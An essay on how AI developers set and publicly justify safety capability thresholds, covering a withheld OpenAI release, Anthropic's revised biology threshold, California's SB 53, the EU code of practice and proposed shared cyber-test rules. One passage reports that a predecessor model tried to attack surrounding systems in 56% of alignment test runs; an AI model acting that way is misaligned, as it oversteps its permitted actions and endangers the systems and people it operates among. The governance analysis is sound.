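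The public can check that OpenAI did not release the model as planned. Giving up a release is expensive, so the decision is good evidence that the company's standards sometimes constrain it. But the public can't tell from the reported reason how strict those standards are. The September post on Astra had given some alignment results but no pass mark. In one test, Astra never attacked surrounding systems, while its predecessor tried to in 56% of runs. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. An outsider would need the pass mark and both models' results to confirm that it met the standard its predecessor had missed.

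Also in November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of its two biology thresholds, which concerns novel weapons. Under the publicly available description of this threshold, a model crosses it if it can replace scarce experts, so that a well-funded team could develop and use a weapon without recruiting one of a few hundred leading specialists. The weapon must be able to cause harm at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

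The public can't derive the finding from this description. Anthropic says in the policy that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, so nobody outside the company could have said beforehand what result would count as passing it. AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the finding in a November article, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

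Anthropic had also changed the description earlier in the year. In April, the threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" skilled teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged then that, read literally, "many models already" gave significant help, but said that this reading missed the risk it had in mind. The new wording requires a model to replace an expert rather than help, although it also covers somewhat less damaging weapons. It is more precise, and Anthropic published it before testing Mythos 5.2, which made the change more open than the police chiefs' in 2024. But a verdict of "not crossed" in November has a different meaning from the same verdict in April.

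A verdict that lets a company proceed needs stronger public evidence than one that stops it, because the company benefits if the verdict is wrong and nobody notices.

### SB 53 and the EU code of practice

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they define and assess their capability thresholds. The law covers models that a company uses only internally as well as those it sells. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

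The Act lets companies choose their own thresholds. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. The penalty also gives companies a reason to avoid numbers, because a vague commitment is harder to violate than a precise one.

A company that breaks a promise in its best-known safety policy does not necessarily break the law, because the law may enforce a different document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance, notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate framework.

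The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is voluntary. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for models that pose systemic risk, which are separate from the rules for high-risk systems. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The code calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. This brings it closer than SB 53 to thresholds that a regulator can test, although each company still defines its own tiers.

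### Should there be common minimum thresholds?

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that all companies would share, though any company could adopt stricter ones. For cyberattacks, a model would trigger extra safeguards if it completed the simulated network attack at least once within a fixed computing budget. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have triggered these safeguards in April, so the two companies would have had to respond to the same evidence.

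A shared minimum would also reduce the pressure to weaken safeguards. Anthropic no longer promises to meet its most ambitious standards alone, because a company that paused could leave the least careful developers to set the pace. The other companies' frameworks also refer to what rivals do. If each company relaxes its standards because another might, they can all end up with weaker ones than any of them wanted. Anthropic would prefer third parties to govern all the relevant developers, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for harmonised rules on transparency and accountability.

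The main objection is that a common number can look more exact than the measurement behind it. The dollar estimates for cyberattacks have this problem, and so does the simpler rule. The paper would require the lower end of the exact confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to keep one lucky completion from triggering the rule, but a single success is enough to meet that requirement. A model with a true success rate of 5% would have a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten attempts and a 79% chance in 30. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%.

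A better rule would fix the number of attempts and set a limit above zero. If the lower end of a model's interval had to exceed 5%, Mythos Preview, at 26%, would have triggered the safeguards, but GPT-5.5, at 2.5%, would not. Choosing the limit requires a judgement about how much skill is tolerable, which the rule based on zero was meant to avoid.

Tests also go out of date quickly. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, so the test can no longer distinguish it from a more dangerous model. The simulated network attack could soon have the same problem. Results on it also rise with the computing budget, by up to 59% when the budget increases tenfold. A law that fixed today's test and budget could require safeguards for every new model while failing to identify the most dangerous ones. Companies might also treat the minimum as all that anyone can expect of them.

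Partly for these reasons, companies are turning to written arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documentation should be required before frontier training runs continue. An argument can include evidence that a fixed test leaves out, but reviewers may disagree about whether the argument succeeds. Anthropic acknowledges the same difficulty with its own approach.

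A common threshold is easiest to calculate for automated AI research. Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the rate of AI progress, and OpenAI's to a fivefold increase for several months. Twelve months at double speed and three months at five times the speed both give 12 months of extra progress. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a threshold of five times the earlier trend for at least three months. They calculate from benchmark scores that Anthropic's models improved at 2.7 times the trend in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, well below the proposed rate.

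However, the two rules can give different results over other periods. A company that progressed at 2.7 times the trend rate for a year would gain about 20 months of extra progress and exceed Anthropic's doubling threshold, but it would never reach the common minimum. Measuring the extra progress directly would resolve this discrepancy.

The case for common tests is stronger than the case for common limits in dollars or deaths. Companies could run the same cyber tests with the same budget and number of attempts, publish the results, and agree on which result triggers safeguards and on a date for replacing the test. For biology, they could use the same trial design and report confidence intervals, but they should not set a numerical limit until the trials can distinguish a model that multiplies people's scores by 1.97 from one that multiplies them by 2.
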